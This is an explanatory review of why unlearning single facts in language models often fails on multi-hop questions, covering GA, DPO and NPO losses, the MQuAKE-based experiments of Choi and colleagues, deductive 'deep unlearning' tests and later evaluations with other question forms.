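# Multi-hop unlearning failure: when a language model can still use a fact it was trained to forget

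## What unlearning a fact means when facts are connected

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been in its training set. Researchers first developed it for programs that sort images or records into categories. In large language models, the target is often a single fact about a person or a company, and such facts are usually connected to others. A model that no longer names a company's CEO may still answer correctly when asked where "the company's CEO" was born. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Breaking Chains* on two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After unlearning single facts, the models still ranked the right answer first on most questions that used those facts as one step.

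### Removing data without retraining

Much of the motive for unlearning comes from privacy law. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask organisations to erase their personal data, and machine-learning researchers often assume that this right reaches models trained on the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) treats that assumption as unsettled. At the request of Ireland's supervisory authority, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) considered when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The board also restated, as Velli (2024) notes, that people can request erasure when an organisation has processed their data unlawfully.

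Language models have already led to legal disputes. The chatbot Iruda prompted a lawsuit in 2021 after it generated real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) cite this case as a reason for their work in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but a court later overturned the decision, according to Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

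Copyright is the other reason developers commonly give, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. But it is a weak reason to remove a single fact. As Bogen and colleagues point out, US copyright protects an article's wording but not the facts in it, so a publisher may object when a model reproduces a paragraph but has little claim over the fact of who runs Tesla.

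The most direct way to meet a removal request is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch on the rest, which is called exact unlearning. The starting values of the parameters and the order of the data are random, so the same training procedure gives a slightly different model each time. The formal standard therefore compares distributions of models. Exact unlearning must produce models with the same probabilities as training on $D$ without $D_f$, where $D$ is the training set and $D_f$ is the forget set, the data to remove. Xu and colleagues stress that agreement on a finite list of test questions is a much weaker condition.

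Retraining a large language model for every request is too expensive to be practical, so developers use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to approximate a retrained one. The strict definition uses two small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to limit how much the results of unlearning and retraining can differ. For any set of possible models, the probability that retraining produces a model in the set is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that unlearning does, plus $\delta$, and the same holds with retraining and unlearning swapped. The methods used on language models in practice have the same aim but don't guarantee such a bound.

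A privacy request may identify particular documents, but a language model may have learned a fact from any number of texts that nobody has listed. Choi and colleagues follow common practice and represent each fact with a short sentence or question-and-answer pair. Their forget set is a collection of these items, and their retain set holds the facts the model should keep.

### What the training losses push on

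A fact in this literature is a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Tesla, chief executive officer, Elon Musk). A model has the fact if it can supply the object when given the subject and relation. "Who is the CEO of Tesla?" is a single-hop question because one stored fact is enough to answer it.

Unlearning methods turn the removal of such a fact into a loss, a number that further training tries to make small. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the stored answer, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over a dataset. Gradient ascent (GA), which Jang and colleagues introduced for removing chosen token sequences from language models, reverses the ordinary training objective:

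$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

Lowering this makes the stored answer less likely. GA does not specify what the model should output instead, and it has no stopping point. Cutting the answer's probability from 50% to 5% lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 0.05% to 0.005%, so training keeps reducing the probability long after the answer has become unlikely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this soon makes the model's general abilities collapse and its output turn to gibberish.

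Direct preference optimization (DPO) began as a way to train models on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. For unlearning, the preferred response $y_w$ is a refusal such as "I don't know" and the dispreferred response $y_l$ is the stored answer:

$$L_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

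Here $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability over the stored answer, with each probability measured relative to the original model's. This teaches the model to decline the question, but it can also learn to decline unrelated ones. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models trained this way tended to answer commonsense questions with "I don't know" too.

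Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the dispreferred half. Write $\rho$ for the stored answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. With the refusal gone, the loss simplifies to:

$$L_{NPO} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log(1 + \rho^{\beta})]$$

Like GA, NPO lowers the probability of the stored answer, but its push weakens as that probability falls. Zhang and colleagues show that the NPO gradient is the GA gradient times a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.02. For a simple logistic model, they prove that the parameters drift away in proportion to the number of training steps under GA, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. They also multiply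 the loss by $2/\beta$, a factor that Choi and colleagues leave out. This factor changes how much forgetting counts once a developer adds a second term to the loss, but it does not move the minimum of the loss taken alone.

That second term is retention training, written +RT, which is ordinary training on the retain set $D_r$:

$$L_r = -\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] \qquad L = \alpha L_f + (1-\alpha) L_r$$

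$L_f$ is any one of the three forgetting losses, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between forgetting and retention. A small $\alpha$ protects the retained facts but weakens forgetting.

Each of these terms is an average over listed items. For the Tesla fact, the forget set contains the question "Who is the CEO of Tesla?" with the answer "Elon Musk". A question about the birthplace of Tesla's CEO has different wording and a different answer, and it appears in neither set. Training may still affect it as a side effect, because all questions share the same parameters. If Musk's birthplace is in the retain set, the second term reinforces that fact, which can help the model answer the question.

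*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by intention, with GA and NPO meant to remove knowledge and refusal training meant only to suppress it. Both groups have the gap just described. Even a method that removed the association between one question and one answer would not determine what happens to related questions.

### The Tesla chain

The facts that Tesla's CEO is Elon Musk and that Elon Musk was born in Pretoria can be written as the triples (Tesla, chief executive officer, Elon Musk) and (Elon Musk, place of birth, Pretoria). The object of the first is the subject of the second, so they form a chain, and we can ask "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" Choi and colleagues call any question that combines several facts multi-hop. This one is also a chain question, because the answer to each step is the subject of the next. The question doesn't mention Musk, so a model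 that reasons through the chain has to supply his name itself, whether or not it writes the name down.

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the first fact and leaves the second alone. The model should no longer be able to answer "Who is the CEO of Tesla?", but it should still answer "Pretoria" when asked "Where was Elon Musk born?", because nobody asked to remove that fact. In the view of Choi and colleagues, the model should also fail the chain question, because without the first fact it can't get from Tesla to Musk's birthplace. In their motivating story, Musk asks for his personal information to be removed. If the model still describes him when someone refers to him as "Tesla's CEO", the developer has fulfilled his request only for direct questions.

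### A link in the chain, or the answer itself

Discussions of unlearning and reasoning often treat two failures with different consequences as one. In the Tesla case, the target fact, which the developer set out to remove, is one link in the chain of facts, and the model fails by still answering the whole question. Its answer, "Pretoria", reveals something about Tesla's CEO but does not name him, since many people were born there.

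The answer to a multi-hop question sometimes reveals the fact the model was trained to forget. Suppose the target fact is that a violinist lives in France, and the model still answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of the country where she lives. Anyone can infer from "Paris" that she lives in France. Whether someone can recover the target fact this way therefore depends on the next relation in the chain, and on how many of its subjects share the same object.

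The other failure occurs when the target fact can be deduced from facts the model retains. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with an invented family. The model unlearns the target fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but retains the facts that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross. These two facts imply the target fact under the rule that if X's husband is Z, and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. A stepchild would be an exception to this rule in a real family, but Wu and colleagues treat the rule as certain. Facts that imply the target in this way are its supporting facts. Wu and colleagues define deep unlearning as removing a fact so that it can no longer be deduced from what the model retains.

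This kind of inference recovers the target fact whenever the rule holds. A person can ask the model two single-hop questions, about Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, and draw the conclusion without relying on the model's reasoning. In the Tesla failure, by contrast, the model has to produce the chained answer itself.

The remedies are also opposite. To stop the Tesla answer, forgetting has to spread forward to questions that depend on the target fact, but to keep the fact about Camila Flores from being inferred, it has to spread backward to at least one of the facts that imply it. This means deleting a true fact that nobody asked to delete. A method could do well at one task and badly at the other.

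### How far forgetting should spread

Choi and colleagues expect the chained answer to disappear, but they allow that people may disagree over "how many hops should be unlearned", or over whether some multi-hop knowledge should be unlearned at all. In their limitations section, they warn that trying to train such knowledge away could be catastrophic, since all knowledge might be connected through hops.

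Part of this worry goes away if one distinguishes chained answers from the single facts they depend on. Removing one fact breaks every chain that uses it, whether the question asks for the birthplace of Tesla's CEO or for the capital of the country where that person was born, and no other single fact has to be removed. On this reading, the number of hops hardly matters. In practice, training strong enough to stop the model from answering the long questions could still damage the retained facts those questions depend on. A harder problem is deciding what the model should be compared with.

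Choi and colleagues also define unlearning in the usual way, as making the model behave as if the removed data had never been used. The two standards can conflict. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out that a model retrained without certain examples may still get them right, because it generalises from similar ones. In their illustration, someone removes two circles and a star from a training set of shapes. The retrained model still recognises the removed circles, since plenty of other circles remain, but no longer recognises the star. They propose calling this kind of removal "untraining" and reserving "unlearning" for the more ambitious goal of matching a model that never saw any example of the concept.

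For a fact as widely reported as Tesla's leadership, the difference is large. Deleting one sentence from a web-sized training set would leave thousands of others, and the retrained model would still name Musk and answer the chain question. By the untraining standard, that is a success. The broader standard requires deleting every text that carries the fact, and someone has to decide which texts those are, including whether a report of Musk addressing Tesla's shareholders counts. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with Spiderman. Removing only identifiably copyrighted images misses people in Halloween costumes, while removing everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue takes out far more than anyone intended. They add that a deletion request under the GDPR may have nothing to do with what the model outputs afterwards, so the law does not settle the scope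 either.

Whichever standard is chosen, the model may also have learned the chained answer directly. For example, a model trained on a magazine profile of "Tesla's Pretoria-born chief executive" may have learned to associate Tesla's CEO with Pretoria without using Musk's name. Researchers who edit facts in language models call this a shortcut, and it can remain after the model unlearns the link between Tesla and Musk. Whether the shortcut should also be removed depends on the purpose of the request. A person who wants to stop being identifiable as Tesla's CEO would probably want it removed, but a developer deleting one named record has no obvious reason to look for it.

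A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong link. Choi and colleagues asked a model, before any unlearning, for the continent of a country connected with the French sports club Castres Olympique. By their account, the intermediate answer should have been France. The model used the United Kingdom instead, but its final answer, "Europe", was still correct. Because there are few continents, many different chains lead to the same final answer, so a correct final answer is weaker evidence that a link has survived than a correct answer to a question about the link itself.

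## What happened to chain questions after single facts were unlearned

Choi and colleagues needed chain questions built from facts they could remove one at a time. They took the questions from research on knowledge editing, which replaces a fact in a trained model with a new one.

### From an editing dataset to an unlearning test

The dataset *MQuAKE* (2023) tests whether a change to one fact reaches the questions that depend on it. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer to "Who is the British prime minister married to?" Each question depends on a chain of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's builders used 37 kinds of relation and the most common 20% of entities, then had GPT-3.5-turbo write three versions of the question for each chain.

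Choi and colleagues discarded the edits and kept the 10,460 original facts. They ran the experiment with forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of these facts (104, 523 and 1,046). A chain question was added to the forget set if any of its links was in it. The largest forget set had 1,036 chain questions with an average of 2.3 links, and in most of them the model had to unlearn only one link. The retain set's 976 test chains contain no fact from the forget set, so they show how the training affected chain questions in general.

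Two details affect how to read the results. Any fact that appeared in more than two chain questions went to the retain set, so a widely shared fact, such as France being in Europe, was never a target for unlearning. The targeted facts are probably more specific, like the country of a particular club, and those tend to come early in a chain. Retention training used only a random sample of the retained facts, equal in number to the forget set (523 out of 7,322 in the 5% runs).

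Choi and colleagues tested GA, DPO and NPO on two models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Microsoft's smaller Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct. They ran each method with and without retention training, for up to five passes over the data. The published scores are averages over three random seeds. Llama lost knowledge it was supposed to keep more easily than Phi did, so they gave the forgetting loss a weight of 0.1 for Llama and 0.4 for Phi.

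They scored the results in three ways. Probing accuracy is the share of questions for which the model ranks the correct answer first. ROUGE-L recall is the length of the longest sequence of words from the correct answer that appears in the same order in the model's written output, as a share of the correct answer's length. The language modelling loss is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability, so a higher loss on the forget set means more forgetting.

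### What the models still ranked first

Without retention training, every method severely damaged both models within one pass. Under GA, Llama's probing accuracy on retained single-hop questions fell from 98.9% to 12.4%, and its written answers had no overlap with the correct ones, so only the runs with retention training (+RT) are informative about chain questions. The table gives the probing accuracy, in percent, that Choi and colleagues report for the 5% forget set.

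| Model and method | Forget set, single-hop | Forget set, chain | Retain set, single-hop | Retain set, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Llama, GA+RT | 66.8 | 88.3 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| Llama, DPO+RT | 65.4 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 95.4 |
| Llama, NPO+RT | 66.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Phi, original | 89.1 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 81.5 |
| Phi, GA+RT | 34.9 | 80.9 | 65.8 | 85.3 |
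| Phi, DPO+RT | 38.8 | 91.1 | 81.1 | 95.1 |
| Phi, NPO+RT | 36.6 | 88.5 | 73.3 | 90.2 |

With NPO and retention training, Llama's score on the forgotten facts fell by about 32 points, but its score on the chain questions that use them fell by only 8. Phi forgot far more of the single facts, with its score falling from 89.1% to 36.6%, but its score on the chain questions rose from 81.4% to 88.5%. Choi and colleagues suggest that Phi had previously seen too little of this kind of data, so retention training improved its scores on retained questions. This could also have raised its score on the chain questions that use forgotten facts.

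The retain set makes it possible to subtract such general effects. Llama's retained chains lost 2.9 points under NPO, so only about 5 of the 8 points lost on forget-set chains can come from the unlearned fact. For single-hop questions, the same subtraction leaves a loss of about 28 points. In Phi, the retained chains gained 8.7 points and the forget-set chains gained 7.1, a difference of less than 2 points, although the correct answer no longer ranked first for more than half of the forgotten facts.

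Scores on forget-set chains fell further when the forget set was larger, but Choi and colleagues attribute this to general forgetting, and their results support that reading. Under NPO, Llama's score on forget-set chains fell by 6.7 points with 1% of the facts to forget and by 18.5 points with 10%, while its score on retained chains fell by 1.6 and 14.2 points. Across all three methods and all three forget-set sizes, Llama lost between 2.4 and 5.4 points more on forget-set chains than on retained chains, and this gap did not widen as the forget set grew. Unlearning 5% of the facts with NPO also lowered Llama's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, from 77.1% to 61.3%, although Phi's score hardly changed.

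### What a probing accuracy of 90% means

Choi and colleagues describe the 90.0% as the share of chain questions from which the correct answer could still be extracted, but that claim is too strong for this measure. The original Llama ranked the right answer first on 98.1% of these questions, yet its written answers had a ROUGE-L recall of only 29.2%. After NPO with retention training, the recall was 29.1%, so unlearning barely changed the written answers, which were already poor. Someone who asked the model these questions would have gotten the right answer far less than 90% of the time.

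The written answers also show that the single facts were weakly unlearned. Llama's recall on forgotten single-hop questions fell only from 58.1% to 51.2%. On retained ones it rose from 60.0% to 74.0%, perhaps because retention training taught the model to answer in the dataset's style. The gap between the two groups after training reflects real forgetting, but the model still wrote out about half of the forgotten answers. Choi and colleagues put retention first when they tuned the training, which made weak unlearning more likely.

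The loss results differ somewhat from the ranking results. For Llama under NPO, the loss rose from 1.1 to 5.6 on forget-set chains and from 1.0 to 3.6 on retained chains. The forget-set text had become much less probable, and its probability had fallen more than that of the retained text. A ranking can't show this drop as long as the wrong answers lose probability too.

The scores depend heavily on which answers the probe ranks, which Choi and colleagues do not specify. They define the measure only as precision at 1, which gives a question a score of 1 if the correct object ranks first and 0 otherwise. *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Choi, Min and Choo, 2024) had defined it the same way. Its models, of up to about 3 billion parameters, scored around 30% on English facts before any unlearning, so precision at 1 does not automatically produce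 scores near 100%.

The probe probably ranks a short list of answers, perhaps the objects that occur with the same relation, rather than the model's whole vocabulary. Llama collapsed after DPO without retention training, and its written answers to forget-set chain questions had a recall of 1.0%. Yet the probe still put the correct answer first for 32.1% of those questions, which a collapsed model could hardly do if the probe ranked every word in its vocabulary. If the list is short, a model with no knowledge of a fact would still get some questions right, and it would get many right for a relation with few possible objects, such as continents.

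### No retrained model to compare with

A model retrained without the forgotten facts would show how far the chain score should have fallen, but Choi and colleagues don't have one. They compare against the original model, which has the fact, and the retained chains, which don't involve it.

That score could be well above zero. *PeriUn* compared original and retrained networks and found that most of the changed predictions were for samples near a decision boundary, where a small shift can change the category. Easier samples mostly kept their old answers, and a chain question whose answer is "Europe" may behave similarly. A researcher could measure this score with invented facts, by training one copy of a model on all of them and another on all but the forget set. For real facts, a simpler check would be to remove the subject from the question and see whether the model still ranks the same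 answer first.

### Chain questions with a missing link

MQuAKE's questions contain errors. Zhong and colleagues audited the dataset and found that up to 33% or 76% of its questions and answers were corrupted, depending on which part is used and how many edits are active. These figures mostly don't apply here, because the corruption they measure comes mainly from edits that contradict each other or spill over into questions that should have stayed the same, and Choi and colleagues discarded the edits.

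Another error the audit found does carry over. Some chain questions leave out a link. One chain runs from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but all three versions of the question are only about Mohler's own religion. A model that had completely forgotten where Mohler works could still legitimately answer them. Zhong and colleagues counted 2,830 such cases among the 9,218 in MQuAKE-CF, the larger part of the dataset, and 233 among the 1,868 in MQuAKE-T. They searched each question for synonyms of the relations it should mention. Since no list of synonyms is complete, some of the flagged questions may be sound.

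Nobody has published how many of these cases were among Choi and colleagues' chain questions, or how often the missing link was the forgotten fact. If the share was close to the 31% in MQuAKE-CF, it could account for many of the answers that survived unlearning. It would also make the comparison between single-hop and chain questions unfair, because some of the chain questions would not depend on the forgotten fact.

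### Why the right answer survives

Even where the question is sound, the answer may survive because the model never lost the fact. Two thirds of the facts Llama was trained to forget still ranked first. But retained facts can't explain all the surviving answers. If a chain worked only when its forgotten link still ranked first, the chain score would be at most about 67% for Llama and 37% for Phi. The actual scores were 90.0% and 88.5%. The 67% and 37% limits are rough because a forgotten fact may belong to one chain, two or none, but the gaps of 23 points for Llama and 52 for Phi are too large to result from this uneven matching between facts and chains.

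A fact that has dropped to second place may also still influence a later step in the chain, even if the model favours another name when asked directly. Probing accuracy doesn't distinguish a fact in second place from one that has vanished, so the published scores can't measure how often this happens.

Shortcuts and guesses would explain the gap more directly. A model may have learned a direct link between the first and last entities, such as Tesla's CEO and Pretoria. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) also describes a relation-object shortcut, in which the wording alone suggests a common answer. For example, a phrase ending in "the country of" makes "United States" a good guess whoever the question is about.

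Such shortcuts are common in questions of this kind. In an earlier dataset of chain questions about celebrities, Yang and colleagues found that 85% of subject-answer pairs appeared together in at least one document of a large public training corpus. They then built a dataset without pairs that appeared together and excluded questions that a model could answer with the subject removed. Models scored about a third as high on it as on a comparable dataset without these precautions. When models had to answer without writing out steps, the best of the 41 tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, combined two facts they knew in only about 8% of cases.

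That makes the original Llama's 98.1% on chain questions look suspicious. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues required the model to produce the answer and mostly used questions that link two facts through a year, which models find very hard. When the link was a country, the best models succeeded more than 80% of the time, and many MQuAKE chains pass through countries. Even so, a model with 8 billion parameters is unlikely to have followed nearly every chain of two to four links without writing out the steps. The high score more likely came from cues in the questions and a probe with few candidate answers, and unlearning one link would leave those cues in place.

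The Castres Olympique question fits this explanation. The original Llama reached the correct answer, "Europe", through the United Kingdom, while the version unlearned with GA and retention training reached it through France. Choi and colleagues ask for the country of origin of "the Castres Olympique sport's team", a garbled phrase that could refer to the club's sport, rugby union, which comes from England. Elsewhere in their paper, they use a question of that form about the sport that Tottenham Hotspur plays. On either reading, one of the two models reached the right continent through the wrong country.

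Research on editing suggests that shortcuts play a smaller role. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes about 20% of post-edit failures on chain questions to shortcuts between the first and last entities. In those cases, the two entities tended to appear together more often in text. The figure leaves out lucky guesses from the relation alone. These matter more in unlearning, where every lucky guess at the old answer counts as a failure to forget, than in editing, where the model has to give a new answer to succeed.

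A third explanation is that a model looks up a fact in different layers depending on how the question uses it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, studied GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. When they gave it a two-step question, information about the unnamed linking entity peaked in layers 15 to 17, and information about the final answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the linking entity in the middle layers made the final answer less probable. They found no such sequence when the question named the entity directly. They concluded that a model retrieves a fact from shallow layers when asked for it directly, and from deeper layers when the fact is a later step in a chain.

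An edit made with direct questions would then change only the shallow copy. Zhang and colleagues tested this by editing facts such as Spain's capital, which they changed from Madrid to Hartford. The model gave the new answer 64.29% of the time when the edited fact was the first link in the chain, as in a question about the mayor of Spain's capital, but only 2.93% of the time when it was the second, as in a question about the capital of the country where Barcelona is. Using two-step questions to edit the deeper layers as well raised overall accuracy on chain questions from 15.94% to 28.38%, but using the same questions to edit the shallow layers had no effect.

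This is good evidence about editing, but it fits the unlearning results less well. The editing method changes a few chosen layers, while the GA, DPO and NPO losses don't limit training to the shallow ones. The position of the forgotten link is a bigger problem. The rule about shared facts suggests that the forgotten links mostly came first in their chains. If so, GPT-J's behaviour implies that the forgetting should have carried over to the chain questions, but it mostly didn't. Choi and colleagues do not break down their scores by link position, which would be the obvious way to test the idea.

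Whether a model works through a chain layer by layer is disputed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that shallow layers already recall knowledge needed for later steps, and that the attention mechanism then extracts whatever is relevant to the answer. On this account, the order that earlier researchers saw is only the most probable path, and a model takes a shortcut when it uses this early recall directly. The paper's experiments suggest that such direct recall matters more in weaker models and on harder questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini are small by current standards, so this would again suggest that they use shortcuts.

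*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also reports that forgotten knowledge is often easier to recover through multi-hop questions than through single-hop ones, so the pattern is not limited to one dataset or one pair of models. The most useful figure missing from the original experiment is the chain score for only those questions where the forgotten link no longer ranks first and the model can't guess the answer with the subject removed.

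## Later tests: deduction, other question forms and recovery attacks

A model can answer a chain question correctly from a surviving fact, a shortcut or a lucky guess, so a correct answer doesn't show what it still knows. Later researchers tested whether the forgotten fact follows from facts the model retains, whether the model reveals it when the question takes another form, and whether an attack can recover it. These tests support different conclusions. A fact may follow from others even if no trace of it remains in the weights. If the model recovers the fact after an attack that supplied no new information, the weights probably still contained it.

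### Deducing the target from retained facts

Wu and colleagues give deep unlearning an exact definition. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows before unlearning, $U$ the facts it has lost afterwards and $R$ a set of rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ contains the retained facts and everything that follows from them under the rules. A method has deeply unlearned the target fact $k$ if

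$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

Different deletions can achieve this. In the Camila Flores example, the model could lose the target and the fact about her husband, or the target and the fact about Wyatt's father. Wu and colleagues call such a set minimal if restoring any part of it makes the target deducible again. Recall is the share of a minimal set $U^*$ that the model has lost, and if there are several minimal sets, the one with the highest share counts:

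$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows. The target remains deducible unless recall is 1. If the best-matching minimal set has five facts and the model has lost four of them, recall is 0.8, but the target can still be deduced using the fifth.

Real knowledge bases had too many gaps and errors for this test, so Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules that connect the relationships. They trained four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on these facts, then made each model unlearn one family fact in each of 55 separate runs. Besides GA and NPO, they tested two methods that start by training a copy of the model until it overfits the target. The task vector method subtracts the resulting change in the weights from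 the original model. Who's Harry Potter lowers the probability of words that the overfitted copy makes more likely, without changing the original model's weights.

GA could remove the target itself with little other damage, but no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. The best result at a recall of 0.8 came from GA on Llama2-7B, which lost 23% of the other facts. Keeping that loss to 20% limited recall to 0.75 at best. When used to remove a single fact, the methods therefore either left it deducible or destroyed more than a fifth of what the model should have kept. The task is hard partly because blocking every route to a single family fact can require more than ten deletions. Finding all the minimal sets is also computationally hard, so Wu and colleagues searched only a sample of them, and the true recall may be somewhat higher than the published figures.

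Unlearning mostly damaged related facts. At the same level of recall, GA left both Llama models with more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. The larger models also did better than the smaller ones, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a better grasp of how the facts are connected.

None of this shows that the target was still in the weights, only that someone could deduce it.

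Few facts outside an invented family follow from others with certainty, so Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replaced the fixed rules with a judge model. They used real facts from YAGO3-10, a knowledge base built largely from Wikipedia, and chose 200 targets for each of two models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After unlearning, they asked each model about facts connected to the target's subject, which it could answer with "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". They kept the facts that the model confirmed with enough confidence and followed them for up to three links. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the target followed from these facts alone.

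One fact the model was trained to forget was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Wei and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its three possible answers, which runs from 0 to about 1.58 bits. Unlearning raised the uncertainty about this fact from 0.252 to 1.127, above their cutoff of 1. But the model still confirmed that B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the forgotten fact from these two. The inference is a good guess, not a deduction, because a property company may own buildings by many architects.

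Their effectiveness score is the average proportional fall in the judge's rating after unlearning. A score of 1 means the judge can no longer infer any target, and 0 means unlearning made no difference. For comparison, they ran a direct test in which the judge saw only the model's confidence in the target itself. Including the supporting facts lowered the score by at least 20% in 33 of the 40 combinations of model, method and training setup.

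That percentage often makes the effect look larger than it was, because the score on the direct test was already below 0.25 in 25 of the 40 combinations. Training Llama on random labels, for instance, scored 0.027 directly and 0.007 with the supporting facts, which is a drop of 74%, but the method had barely worked to begin with. A fairer example is NPO on Llama when training adjusted only a small number of added parameters, which left the model's answers unchanged on about 94% of neighbouring facts. Supporting facts weakened the unlearning there by about 15%, lowering the score from 0.690 to 0.585.

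The judge seems reasonably reliable. Wei and colleagues read its reasoning on 50 targets and found no case where it had used outside knowledge, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. As with the invented family, though, the results concern what someone could infer. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses a similar graph of supporting facts to decide which to delete along with the target.

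### Asking in another form

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FaithUn*, tested chain questions again, with facts about 200 famous people. They stopped unlearning when a model did no better than chance on three-option questions about the forgotten facts, a much stricter condition than Llama met in the experiment by Choi and colleagues. They reported one combined score for the chains, the average of the share of affected chains the model got wrong and the share of other chains it got right. A score of 50 means the model was equally accurate on both. Six standard methods scored between 48.3 and 53.2 on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, so even after thorough forgetting of the single facts, accuracy on the affected chains was at most about 6 points below accuracy on the others.

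One of their examples suggests that the training had instead partly taught the model to avoid a particular answer, whoever the question was about. After GA with retention training made the model forget where Khloé Kardashian was born, the probability of "Los Angeles" as the birthplace of the singer Jamie Grace fell from 0.56 to 0.26. By contrast, forgetting Ellen DeGeneres's citizenship left the probability of "United States dollar" as her country's currency at 0.58, because nothing in the training had discouraged that answer.

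In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Haoting Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o write questions with six logical structures, not only chains. One structure is modus tollens, which concludes that a claim is false because something it implies is false. In their Harry Potter example, every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and X does not, so X is not his student. Another is disjunctive syllogism, which works by elimination. If the Minister is either Fudge or Scrimgeour, and it isn't Scrimgeour, it must be Fudge.

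They measured forget quality as the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removes:

$$FQ = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 20% has a forget quality of 75%. A negative value means the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent.

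| Method | Single-hop | Chain | Modus tollens | Disjunctive syllogism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 72.0 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 27.6 | 34.9 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 10.6 | 81.3 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 78.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | -16.3 | -43.9 | 71.0 |

The last three methods work differently from those described so far. RMU pushes the model's internal representation of the forget set towards a random direction. PALU evens out the probabilities of the most likely words where a sensitive answer would begin. Attention shifting makes the model attend less to key words in the forget set.

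Task vectors had a forget quality of 63.5% on chains but only 27.6% on modus tollens, so testing only on chains would miss the weaker result. The hardest structure varied by method. GA did best on modus tollens and worst on elimination, while RMU, PALU and attention shifting did far better on elimination than on any other structure in the table.

It is less clear whether a correct answer to such a question counts as a leak. A model that had never heard of Dumbledore could conclude that X is not his student, because the question states the rule. An elimination question that names both candidates also contains enough information to answer it. Qian and colleagues do not report how a model without the forgotten facts would score, so some of the accuracy that remained after unlearning may come from ordinary logic.

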